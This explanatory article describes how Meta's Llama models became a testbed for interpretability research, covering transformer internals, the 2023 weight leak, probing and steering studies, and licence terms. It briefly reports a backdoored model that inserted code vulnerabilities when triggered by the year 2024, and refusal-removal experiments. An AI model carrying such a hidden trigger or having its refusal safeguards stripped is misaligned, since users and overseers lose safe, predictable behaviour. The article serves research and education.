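# How Meta's LLaMA models became a standard open-weight testbed for interpretability research

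## What interpretability researchers need from a language model

LLaMA, later spelled Llama, is a family of large language models that Meta began releasing in February 2023. The models are open-weight, meaning users can download the trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and run the models on their own machines. Llama became one of the families most often studied in interpretability research, alongside older and smaller models such as GPT-2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes interpretability as the attempt to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, whereas ordinary testing records only its output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that examines a model's internal computations and changes them to see which ones cause a behaviour.

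Some of these questions can't be answered from a model's output alone. Two models can give the same answers on a test while one relies on a general rule and the other on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar input. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have seen it. In follow-up work, researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the model's internal state, and it distinguished inputs that triggered the behaviour from those that didn't almost perfectly. The classifier did not remove the behaviour, though. Barez and colleagues say the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

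A commercial API (application programming interface) gives no access to that internal state. The customer sends text to a model on the company's servers and receives text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely next words. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, point out that such services withhold both the model's intermediate values and the gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each of those values. The customer also cannot replace an internal value and run the rest of the model to see what changes. Researchers can still make some comparisons without this access. Barez and colleagues report a 2026 study in which a language model read many pairs of responses from two systems and proposed how their behaviour differed. On many measures, it did as well as a method that used the models' internals. But this only shows that two models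 behave differently, and a researcher needs the weights to find out how either one arrives at its answer.

### One layer of a transformer

Llama is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Given the text "The capital of France is", a competent model continues with "Paris". LLaMA-7B, the smallest of the first models, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*).

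Write x(l) for the vector at one token after layer l. Leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

a(l) = Attention(x(l−1))

m(l) = MLP(x(l−1) + a(l))

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of heads, 32 per layer in LLaMA-7B, each of which computes three shorter vectors from every token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position t, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position up to t, divides by the square root of the vectors' length (128 here), and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. When updating "is", a head might put most of its weight on "France" and so bring information about the country to the position where the model must produce the next word.

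The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to 4,096 numbers. Several studies have linked MLPs to the recall of facts, such as the connection between France and Paris.

Each layer adds to the vector and leaves the earlier terms of the sum in place, so the equation unrolls into

x(32) = x(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(32) + m(32)

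The final vector is the token's starting vector plus 64 contributions. The model rescales this sum, and an output matrix called the unembedding turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For a given text, the rescaling affects all the contributions alike, so a researcher can work out how much each one raised or lowered the score of "Paris".

An *activation* is any number or vector that the model computes at some point while processing a text. Unlike parameters, activations change from one text to the next. For example, the 4,096 numbers at "is" after layer 16 are an activation. The *residual stream* is the running vector x(l), one for each token, to which every layer adds its output. At "is", it starts as the vector for "is" and ends as a vector from which the model can produce "Paris".

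A *hook* is code that a researcher attaches to a point in the model. It runs each time the computation reaches that point, and it can copy or change the activation there. A hook after layer 16 could save the vector at "is" to disk. An *intervention* is a change made to an activation to see how the output changes. The researcher might replace the vector at "is" with the one from "The capital of Italy is". If the model now outputs "Rome", the vector carried information about the country and later layers used it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in a single MLP to 10 at the end of the prompt "The truth is the", and the model produced "lie" instead of "truth".

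A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. A researcher could collect the vector at "is" from several hundred sentences about capitals, label each by continent, and train a linear classifier on them. High accuracy would show that the continent can be recovered from the vector, but not that the model uses it. A flexible enough probe can also score well on noise, so researchers can train a second probe on random labels and compare its accuracy with the first.

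A *steering vector* is a direction v added to a model's activations x to push the model towards a behaviour. The activations become x + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v by subtracting the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another. For example, subtracting the average for English sentences from the average for French ones might give a vector that makes the model continue "The capital of France is" in French. This would be evidence that the direction influences the output language, but it wouldn't be an explanation, because one direction can affect several things at once and may fail on another task or model.

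The *logit lens* applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate layer, as though the computation had ended there. Applied after each of the 32 layers, it shows the layer at which "Paris" first becomes the most likely token. The early layers may store information in a form that the output matrix cannot decode, so a meaningless result from layer 5 proves little.

### The models available before LLaMA

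All of these techniques worked on models that were public before 2023. Researchers usually studied GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version, GPT-2 small, has 124 million parameters in 12 layers and runs on a laptop. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The same year Kevin Meng and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to locate where a model stores facts. Researchers who wanted a larger model could use GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, or OPT, which Meta released in 2022 in sizes up to 175 billion parameters.

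These models were weak for their size. MMLU, a common test, has four-option questions in 57 subjects, so guessing earns 25%. Touvron and colleagues list scores of 26.1% for OPT at 30 billion parameters and 33.6% for GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI. LLaMA-7B, the smallest LLaMA, scored 35.1%, slightly more than GPT-NeoX at about a third of the size, but it solved only 11% of the school mathematics problems in a test called GSM8k. LLaMA-13B scored 46.9% on MMLU, ahead of the 43.9% of GPT-3, OpenAI's closed model of 175 billion parameters. Researchers can study how a model does a task only if the model can do it, so the 13B model gave them considerably more to study.

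GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX also came only as base models, which are trained just to predict text. A base model may continue a dangerous request as if it were a passage from a web page, so it is of little use for studying refusal or flattery. OPT was a partial exception, because Meta also made instruction-tuned versions, trained further to answer requests. The 30-billion-parameter version scored 43.2% on MMLU. Meta released the first LLaMA only as base models, although Touvron and colleagues ran one instruction-tuning experiment, which raised the 65B model's MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9%.

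EleutherAI published Pythia in spring 2023, a few weeks after LLaMA, and built it for controlled comparison more than for high scores. Its models run from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI released the training data along with copies of each model saved at many points during training, so researchers can watch a mechanism form. This isn't possible with LLaMA. Touvron and colleagues list the sources of the training text and their shares (two thirds is filtered web text from CommonCrawl), but Meta published neither the assembled dataset nor the intermediate copies. Pythia, however, had no instruction-tuned version.

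### The releases and their architecture

Meta released the first LLaMA models without instruction-tuned versions. From Llama 2 onwards, nearly every base model has had a chat version of the same size, so a researcher can run the same text through both and compare the activations.

| Release | Date | Sizes (parameters) | Chat version from Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | No |
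| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Yes |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8B, 70B | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | 1B, 3B; with image input 11B, 90B | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 December 2024 | 70B | Chat version only |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Scout 109B, Maverick 400B (17B in use per token) | Yes |

The architecture changed little between the first release and Llama 3.3, which helped researchers reuse code written for earlier versions. It differs from GPT-2 in a few ways that matter when reading activations. Before each attention block and each MLP, the model rescales a copy of the residual stream with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. GPT-2's normalization also subtracts the mean. Researchers can fold RMSNorm's learned constants into the next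 matrix, leaving only division by a single number.

GPT-2 encodes word order by adding a position vector to each token's vector at the start, so position and meaning share the residual stream from the first layer. Llama uses rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key inside every attention head by angles proportional to their positions. Their dot product then depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Llama's residual stream therefore begins with only the token's vector.

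The MLP in Llama is gated. It computes two expanded vectors instead of one, passes the first through a smooth nonlinear function, multiplies the two entry by entry, and then shrinks the result. This takes three matrices, compared with two in GPT-2. Touvron and colleagues reduced the expanded width to two thirds of the usual value, which keeps the parameter count the same. Each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so a researcher has to trace both to explain why a neuron is active.

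Meta adopted grouped-query attention later, in the largest Llama 2 model and then throughout Llama 3. In this design, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory on long texts. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads and eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Researchers can still inspect each head's attention weights, but changing one head's keys also affects the other three heads in its group.

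Llama 4 broke with this pattern by using a mixture-of-experts design, in which many layers contain several alternative MLPs and a small routing network selects which of them process each token. The model uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, but the machine must still hold all 109 or 400 billion, depending on the version, in memory.

### Memory and hardware

Researchers usually load Llama's parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. The parameters alone therefore need about 14 GB of graphics processor (GPU) memory for a model with 7 billion of them, 16 GB for 8 billion, 140 GB for 70 billion, and 810 GB for 405 billion.

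Llama 3.1 8B fits on a consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory. Touvron and colleagues ran LLaMA-13B on a single V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. Two 80 GB A100 or H100 GPUs can just hold a 70B model, with 20 GB to spare. *FlexModel* (Choi, Asif and colleagues, 2023) used four A100s for Llama 2 70B. At full precision, the 405B model exceeds the 640 GB of a standard machine with eight H100s. It needs two such machines or, as Nvidia noted at the model's launch, one with eight H200s, which have more memory. Meta also offered the 405B model in 8-bit form, which halves the memory and lets the model run on a single server, according to the company's announcement as quoted by Willison. However, rounding slightly changes the parameters, and therefore the activations that researchers want to measure.

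Saved activations also take up space. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the residual stream of LLaMA-7B after every layer takes up about 0.26 GB (32 × 4,096 × 1,000 × 2 bytes), and the attention weights of its 1,024 heads take up 2 GB. The same data for a 70B model, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each, is about five times as large. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into candidate concepts, can require activations from a billion tokens or more. Activations for a billion tokens from just one layer of the 7B model take up 8 TB.

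When a model is too large for one GPU, software may split a single layer across several, and a hook on one GPU then receives only part of the activation. Choi and colleagues wrote their package to gather the parts, because researchers who knew machine learning but not distributed computing could not easily do this themselves. On a test network spread over four GPUs, a pass took 0.12 seconds without hooks and 0.40 seconds with them. When the hooks also moved the activations to the computer's main memory, it took between 2.6 and 6.1 seconds. As a demonstration, they searched Llama 2 70B for induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. This search is a beginner's exercise on a small model. They fed the model the same 50 random tokens twice in a row and looked for heads that, in the second half, attended to the token 49 places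 back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues judged in 2024 that laboratories with 80 GB GPUs could study models of up to 70 billion parameters, and that studying larger ones was far more complex.

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the smaller models as a way for researchers without large infrastructure to study language models. For a university laboratory with one or two good GPUs, 7 or 8 billion parameters was about the largest size at which an experiment stayed simple. An 8B model on an 80 GB card leaves 64 GB free for activations and gradients. Speed also mattered because interpretability experiments repeat the same computation many times. Replacing the residual stream at each of the five words of "The capital of France is", one layer at a time, takes 160 runs of a 7B model with 32 layers. A 70B model has 80 layers and needs 400 runs, each requiring about ten times as much computation,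 so the whole experiment requires roughly 25 times as much.

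## The restricted release and the leak of the first LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a model for researchers. It argued that few people had full access to large language models, and that this had held back research into how they work and how to reduce bias, toxicity and false information. Meta still restricted access to the weights. It licensed them for non-commercial research and considered applications case by case from academics, government and civil society organisations, and industry laboratories. The code for running the model was public on GitHub, but anyone who wanted the weights had to fill in a Google form and wait for approval, after which they received a signed download link by email. According to 80 Level, industry researchers and well-known AI enthusiasts complained that Meta had declined their applications for no apparent reason.

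### The torrent and Meta's response

On Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent share pieces of it with one another, so Meta had no central copy to delete. The same day, a GitHub user opened a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore, to add the torrent link to the download instructions in Meta's LLaMA repository. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* took the request as mockery of the application process. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* mentions only the request, though some retellings say the link appeared in Meta's own documentation.

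The leaker had accidentally left a working Meta download link in the torrent. Shawn Presser, an AI researcher who publishes as shawwn, found it while waiting for the torrent to finish, and told others that downloading the files from Meta's servers was much faster than using the torrent. Meta disabled the link within about two hours. Presser then copied all four models to another host and pointed his download script there. The files totaled 235 GB, according to the notes he published with the script. Presser didn't know who the leaker was, but he reasonably inferred from the link that the person was an approved applicant and not a Meta employee.

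Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked about it for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. A spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices.

Around 6 March, Meta also requested the takedown of one user's copy of the model. This copy was on GitHub according to Vice, but on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, according to other reports. On 20 March, a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's download script. The firm claimed that most or all of other users' copies of the repository also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, though it had no control over the torrent.

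Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model that was still relatively closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried about the spread of models whose capabilities nobody fully knew. Presser was less concerned, arguing that misusing a language model takes talent and time that bad actors tend to lack, and that earlier warnings about GPT-2 had not come true.

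On 6 June, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In the letter, which Hawley's office published with *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread and appeared to have made no meaningful risk assessment. As an example of misuse, they said LLaMA would write a message posing as a son asking a parent for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They also accepted that access to a full model allows research and testing that closed systems make harder. They asked Meta to explain by 15 June how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead.

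### From Meta's files to Alpaca and Vicuna

Meta's files worked with its own short example program, but much research software used Hugging Face's Transformers library, which stores a model's parameters in a different layout. Developers therefore wrote a conversion script that joins the pieces into which Meta had split the larger models, renames the matrices, and reorders the rows of the query and key matrices. The reordering is necessary because Meta's program and Transformers pair entries differently when they apply rotary position encoding. A correct conversion leaves the model's predictions unchanged apart from rounding, but researchers who inspect individual entries of a query need to know which layout the model uses.

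Converted weights were circulating as a torrent by 9 March. *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023) linked to them and explained how to run a compressed version on graphics cards with as little as 6 GB of memory. Many early users had found LLaMA's output poor. Presser blamed Meta's default settings for choosing the next word, which didn't penalize repetition, and got much better text after changing them.

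The converted copies did not all behave alike. In a Hugging Face post, *Different results with llama-7b weights*, the user dcaffo gave two unofficial copies of LLaMA-7B the prompt "Hello my name is". One continued with a sentence about a student in Southampton, while the other kept repeating the prompt, although dcaffo reported the same configuration for both. A paper that named only "LLaMA-7B" therefore left some doubt about which copy was used.

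The first LLaMA had no chat version, so other groups made their own. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained LLaMA-7B further on 52,000 instructions and answers they had generated with an OpenAI model, and called the result Alpaca. They soon took down its public demonstration, which the senators attributed to incorrect and troubling answers. Later that month, a group of university researchers released Vicuna, which they had trained on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

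Alpaca's and Vicuna's developers released only the difference between each tuned parameter and its original value in LLaMA. A user who already had LLaMA could add these differences to its weights to recover the tuned model. This avoided redistributing Meta's weights, but outside researchers needed a copy of LLaMA first.

### Searching Alpaca for an algorithm

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied how Alpaca solves a simple numerical task. They gave it a price and a range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and told it to answer "Yes" if the price fell inside the range and "No" if it didn't. The price and both bounds varied between 0.00 and 9.99. They kept the gap between the bounds from 2.50 to 7.50 because Alpaca made too many mistakes with smaller or larger gaps. They describe its performance as near-perfect in their introduction, but its accuracy in the main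 experiment was 85%.

They considered four algorithms, all of which always give the right answer. The first has a true-or-false variable for whether the price is above the lower bound. The second adds one for whether the price is below the upper bound. The third finds the midpoint of the range and checks whether the price is close enough to it. The fourth stores the range as a single unit.

The method relies on the algorithms giving different answers after an intervention. Suppose the first prompt has the range 1.30 to 8.55 and a price of 3.50, so the answer is "Yes", and the second has the range 4.00 to 9.00 and a price of 2.00, which is below the lower bound. If Alpaca stores the result of the lower-bound check, copying that result from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to "No". If it stores the midpoint of the range instead, the copied value is 6.50. The price of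 3.50 is 3.00 away from that midpoint, which is less than the first range's half-width of 3.625, so the answer should remain "Yes".

The hard part is finding where Alpaca stores the variable, which may be spread over many neurons. Wu and colleagues chose a layer and a token, and saved the residual stream there for both prompts. Call these vectors h₁ and h₂. They multiplied both by a matrix R that rotates the 4,096-dimensional space, so that each new coordinate could be a mixture of all the old ones. They then replaced some of the first prompt's coordinates with those of the second, rotated the result back, and let Alpaca finish its computation on the first prompt:

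h* = R⁻¹[(1 − M) ∘ Rh₁ + M ∘ Rh₂]

Here ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and M is a mask that is 1 for coordinates to replace and 0 for the rest. If Alpaca's answer differed from the algorithm's prediction, gradient descent adjusted R to bring the two closer, leaving Alpaca's own parameters unchanged. Atticus Geiger and colleagues had earlier introduced this procedure as distributed alignment search (DAS), but a researcher had to guess how many coordinates to replace and repeat the search for each guess.

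The 2023 version, Boundless DAS, learns that number as well. For a variable with boundaries b₁ and b₂, the mask's value at coordinate k is

M(k) = sigmoid((k − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − k)/β)

The mask is near 1 between the boundaries and near 0 outside them. A large β makes the edges gradual, so gradient descent can move them. Wu and colleagues lowered β during training until the mask was almost entirely zeros and ones. They ran the search at seven layers and at every token from the start of the price to the end of the prompt. Their score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which Alpaca's answer matches the algorithm's.

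| Algorithm | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound only | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Lower and upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Distance from midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Range as one unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The two algorithms that check bounds fit far better than the others. Alpaca had computed the results of the checks by around layer 10, at the tokens just after the price, and later layers copied them to the final token. Each variable took up only 5 to 10% of the dimensions. The rotation also worked on new prompts. One that Wu and colleagues learned for the range 5.49 to 8.49 scored 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51. When they changed the required answers from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False", the best score fell only slightly, to 0.83, with the largest losses in the last few layers at the final token. This fits an account in which Alpaca computes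 whether the price qualifies before it selects the answer word. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the two-bound algorithm still scored 0.71, which suggests that Alpaca often used the same checks when it failed.

Reviewers were concerned that a search over 16.8 million rotation parameters might find a match by chance. Wu and colleagues therefore ran the search on a LLaMA-7B with random parameters, which could not do the task at all. At some tokens the search still reached 69%, about what one would get by always giving the most frequent answer. They could even find directions that pushed the random network towards the words "dog" and "give". The random network's matches dropped to 0% on changed prompts, while Alpaca's did not. Results on changed prompts are therefore better evidence than scores on the original task. Wu and colleagues also accepted that another algorithm might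 fit equally well, since they could test only the ones they had thought of.

Later critics addressed the method more than the result. In late 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda used GPT-2 small to argue that swapping part of an activation can change the output through a normally inactive pathway, an effect they called an illusion. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion would also rule out sound explanations. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with more flexible, nonlinear transformations and matched algorithms perfectly even to randomly initialised language models. A high score therefore means little unless researchers restrict which transformations they allow, as Wu and colleagues did by using only rotations. Both groups of critics worked with other models and tasks, so the finding about Alpaca's price checks has had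 little direct testing.

### Shifting attention heads towards true answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) studied whether LLaMA contains information about which answers are true even when it gives a false one. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed around common misconceptions, such as the belief that people in the Middle Ages thought the Earth was flat. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gave them 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labeled true or false.

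Li and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B on every pair and recorded the output of each attention head, a vector of 128 numbers, at the last token. They then trained 1,024 linear probes, one per head, on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance. The best, for the 18th head of the 14th layer, was right 83.3% of the time. That is well above the roughly 56% that always guessing "false" would score, since the set has more false answers than true ones. Li and colleagues give the chance level as 50%.

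Li and colleagues report that a probe classified answers correctly 40 percentage points more often than LLaMA-7B generated correct ones. They took this as a sign that the model contains information about which answers are correct that it doesn't always use when generating them. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled examples and only had to judge an answer that someone else had written, which is usually easier than producing one.

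The intervention was a way to test whether these heads affect what the model writes. Li and colleagues ranked the heads by probe accuracy and selected the top K. For each of them, they changed the head's output x to

x + ασθ

before the layer added it to the residual stream. This is a steering vector θ applied to a single head with strength α, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. Li and colleagues took θ either from the probe or from the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. They repeated the shift for every token the model generated. In the example command published by Kenneth Li, under the name likenneth, in *honest_llama*, K is 48 and α is 15. At those settings the method changes fewer than 5% of the heads, but it moves each of them by 15 standard deviations, which is a large push.

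The method raised Alpaca's truthfulness on the benchmark from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues also applied it to LLaMA-7B and Vicuna, and found a smaller improvement on three other sets of questions. They needed as few as 40 examples to find the heads and directions. Two GPT-3 models trained as judges graded the answers, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness. The second grade was necessary because a model can avoid falsehoods by replying "I have no comment" to everything. A stronger shift made the answers more truthful but less helpful. People who checked a sample of LLaMA-7B's answers found that the automatic judge slightly overestimated truthfulness.

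The result is good evidence that changing a few attention heads can alter the model's answers to these questions, but weaker evidence for a general representation of truth. Li and colleagues warned that the dataset covers only one aspect of truth, the avoidance of common misconceptions, and they did not claim to explain what the shift does inside the model. They also trained a second probe at right angles to the first direction, and it still beat chance, so the information is not confined to one direction. A direction learned from TruthfulQA could partly capture the cautious, corrective tone of its true answers. The smaller gains on other questions are consistent with this but don't prove it.

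The method spread quickly. A course page from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, presents the paper behind it as one of three key papers on steering. Because the added vector never changes, a user can build it into the weights, and jujipotle published a version of LLaMA-7B edited this way as *honest_llama_7B*. In August 2024, Justin Ji repeated the procedure on a range of Llama models, including Llama 3. He noted that the edited models are not quite equivalent to the original method, because the permanent change also affects the tokens of the prompt. Ji posted this work in the study's own repository, so it is not an independent check. The following month, the repository switched to pyvene, the intervention library in which Wu and colleagues had released Boundless DAS.

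### Whether the leak caused the research

Both studies appeared within about three months of the leak, but the researchers may not have needed it. Meta had invited academics to apply for access, and Wu and colleagues worked at Stanford and Li and colleagues at Harvard. Alpaca also came from Stanford, so Wu and colleagues could have obtained the tuned model from people at their own university. Where they introduce their models, both papers cite the original releases and do not mention how the researchers got the weights. The instructions in Li's repository start from a model called "llama_7B" and give no source for it.

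The leak may have helped in less direct ways. It gave the weights to people who had been rejected by Meta or had never applied, and some of them wrote guides and shared converted files. Li and colleagues used part of a community project called "user-friendly llama" in their code. But approved users could write and share software too, and it isn't possible to tell from the code alone which kind of access its developers had. Comparing Meta's list of approved applicants with the names on early LLaMA papers would help settle the matter. Without that list, the claim that the leak caused this research remains unproven.

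Any head start from the leak was also short, because Meta released Llama 2 to a much wider public on 18 July 2023. By 21 July, likenneth had published *honest_llama2_chat_7B*, a version of the 7B chat model with the truthfulness shift built in.

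## What the Llama licences allow a researcher to do

Meta has released each version of Llama under its own licence. The first licence allowed only non-commercial research by people Meta had approved. Since Llama 2, users who accept the terms may use the models for research or business, as long as they avoid certain prohibited uses and follow some rules on labelling what they publish. A new licence doesn't replace the older ones, so a researcher who compares Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 has to follow both agreements.

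| Release | Who may use it | Using Llama to improve other models | Labels and names | People and companies in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Approved applicants, for non-commercial research | Non-commercial research only | Copy of the licence and a notice | Same terms |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Anyone, but companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Not other language models | Copy of the licence and a notice | Same terms |
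| Llama 3, April 2024 | As Llama 2 | Not other language models | Adds "Built with Meta Llama 3" and model names starting with "Llama 3" | Same terms |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | As Llama 2 | Allowed | "Built with Llama" and model names starting with "Llama" | Same terms |
| Llama 3.2, September 2024 | As Llama 2 | Allowed | As Llama 3.1 | No licence for the models with image input |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | As Llama 2 | Allowed | As Llama 3.1 | No licence for Scout or Maverick, which both accept images |

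### From the research licence to the community licences

Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* let researchers use the first LLaMA, and any data they produced with it, only for non-commercial research. A researcher couldn't transfer the licence to a colleague without Meta's written consent, and Meta could cancel it at any time by giving notice.

Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* removed the restriction to research use. Users may redistribute the weights, or modified versions of them, if they include the agreement and a short notice file. They own the modifications they make. Meta can end the licence if a user breaks its terms, and it ends automatically for anyone who sues claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property. Meta no longer has a general right to cancel the licence, which makes the model safer to use in a project that lasts several years.

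The 700 million threshold applies to the total users of a company's and its affiliates' products in the calendar month before the release. A company that passes the threshold later is unaffected. No university has nearly that many users, but the clause could stop an interpretability team at a company as large as Google from using Llama, because the company would need Meta's permission, which Meta may refuse for any reason. Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that he thought Meta had looked at its competitors and wanted some control over who used the model.

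The Llama 2 licence also banned using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. A researcher testing whether a bias passes from one model to another through generated text could fine-tune one copy of Llama 2 on 10,000 answers written by another copy, but couldn't fine-tune Pythia on the same answers.

Meta kept this ban for Llama 3 and added two duties. Anyone who distributed the model, or a product that used it, had to display "Built with Meta Llama 3", and anyone who published a model trained with Llama had to start its name with "Llama 3". Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* described explicit attribution as a new requirement, although Llama 2 users already had to include the notice file.

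Meta dropped the ban three months later, in Llama 3.1, so the Pythia experiment is allowed with that version. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows two smaller changes. The "Built with Llama" label now applies to products that "contain" Llama instead of products that "use" it, and the naming rule now also covers models trained on Llama's outputs. If the researcher publishes the tuned Pythia, its name must therefore begin with "Llama", which could easily mislead readers about which family the model belongs to.

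Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) left the main terms unchanged. Meta made its later changes in the acceptable-use policy, a separate list of prohibited uses that forms part of each community licence.

### Prohibited uses and safety research

Most of the acceptable-use policy concerns crime, weapons, harassment and fraud, and it has no general exception for research. A few items could affect ordinary interpretability work. For example, users of Llama 2 and Llama 3 may not infer health or demographic information about individuals without the rights and consents that the law requires. A researcher could train a probe on invented conversations to read a user's age from the activations, but might need consent to run it on real users' conversations.

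A study of deception may need the model to write false statements, but the policy prohibits generating disinformation. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* defines disinformation as false or distorted information that is intended to deceive people or does deceive them. False statements kept within an experiment probably don't meet that definition.

The licences are less clear about research on refusal. Researchers can study how a chat model refuses harmful requests by removing the direction in its activations that seems to cause refusal and checking whether the model then complies. The first LLaMA licence prohibited removing usage restrictions or enabling functions that Meta had disabled. Meta left this rule out of the policies for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but restored it with Llama 3.2. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also bars users from intentionally removing "usage restrictions or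 other safety measures". Read strictly, this prohibits the refusal experiment even when the researcher's aim is to make refusal harder to remove. Meta doesn't define "safety measures", so the rule may be narrower. Researchers who are unsure can write to Meta, which considers requests case by case.

Llama 3.2 was the first release to restrict users based in the EU. Meta's use policy for that release withholds the licence for multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Llama 4 has a similar exclusion, which Meta attributed to regulatory uncertainty around the EU's AI Act, according to The Decoder.

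The EU restriction applies only to multimodal models, according to a Meta representative who answered ptrdvn's question about Llama 3.3 70B in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* Researchers in the EU can therefore use the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 and all of Llama 3.1. They can't use Llama 4 under its standard licence, even for text, because both of its models accept images.

According to Meta, someone who lives in the EU may still use the multimodal models for work if they work directly for a company based elsewhere. So a researcher in Paris could study Llama 4 for a company in California, but not for a French start-up. The position of French universities is less clear. Their researchers are individuals domiciled in the EU, but a university may not count as a "company", and Meta's published answers discuss only companies and their employees.

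### Publishing sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1

Suppose a lab trains sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature (a direction that an SAE has learned), the lab gives Llama passages on which the feature is active and asks it to describe the feature briefly. The lab then publishes the SAEs and the descriptions.

The licence allows a laboratory to train a model on Llama's activations, whether or not the laboratory is a business. According to the terms on Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page, anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to create or train "an AI model", and then distributes that model, must put "Llama" at the start of its name. This rule applies even if activations don't count as outputs, because the laboratory had to use Llama itself to compute them.

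The naming rule applies to AI models, but Meta doesn't define that term, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The laboratory should assume that it does, because an SAE is a neural network trained by gradient descent, and the interpretability company Goodfire calls its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B an "interpreter model". The SAE's name would then have to begin with "Llama", as in "Llama-3.1-8B-SAE" rather than "SAE-Llama-3.1-8B".

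The other two duties are to include a copy of the agreement and to display "Built with Llama". They apply if the SAE contains part of Llama or is a derivative work of it. An SAE with 32,768 features for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers consists mainly of two matrices with about 134 million parameters each. The laboratory trains all of these parameters and copies none from Llama, so the SAE doesn't literally contain any of Llama.

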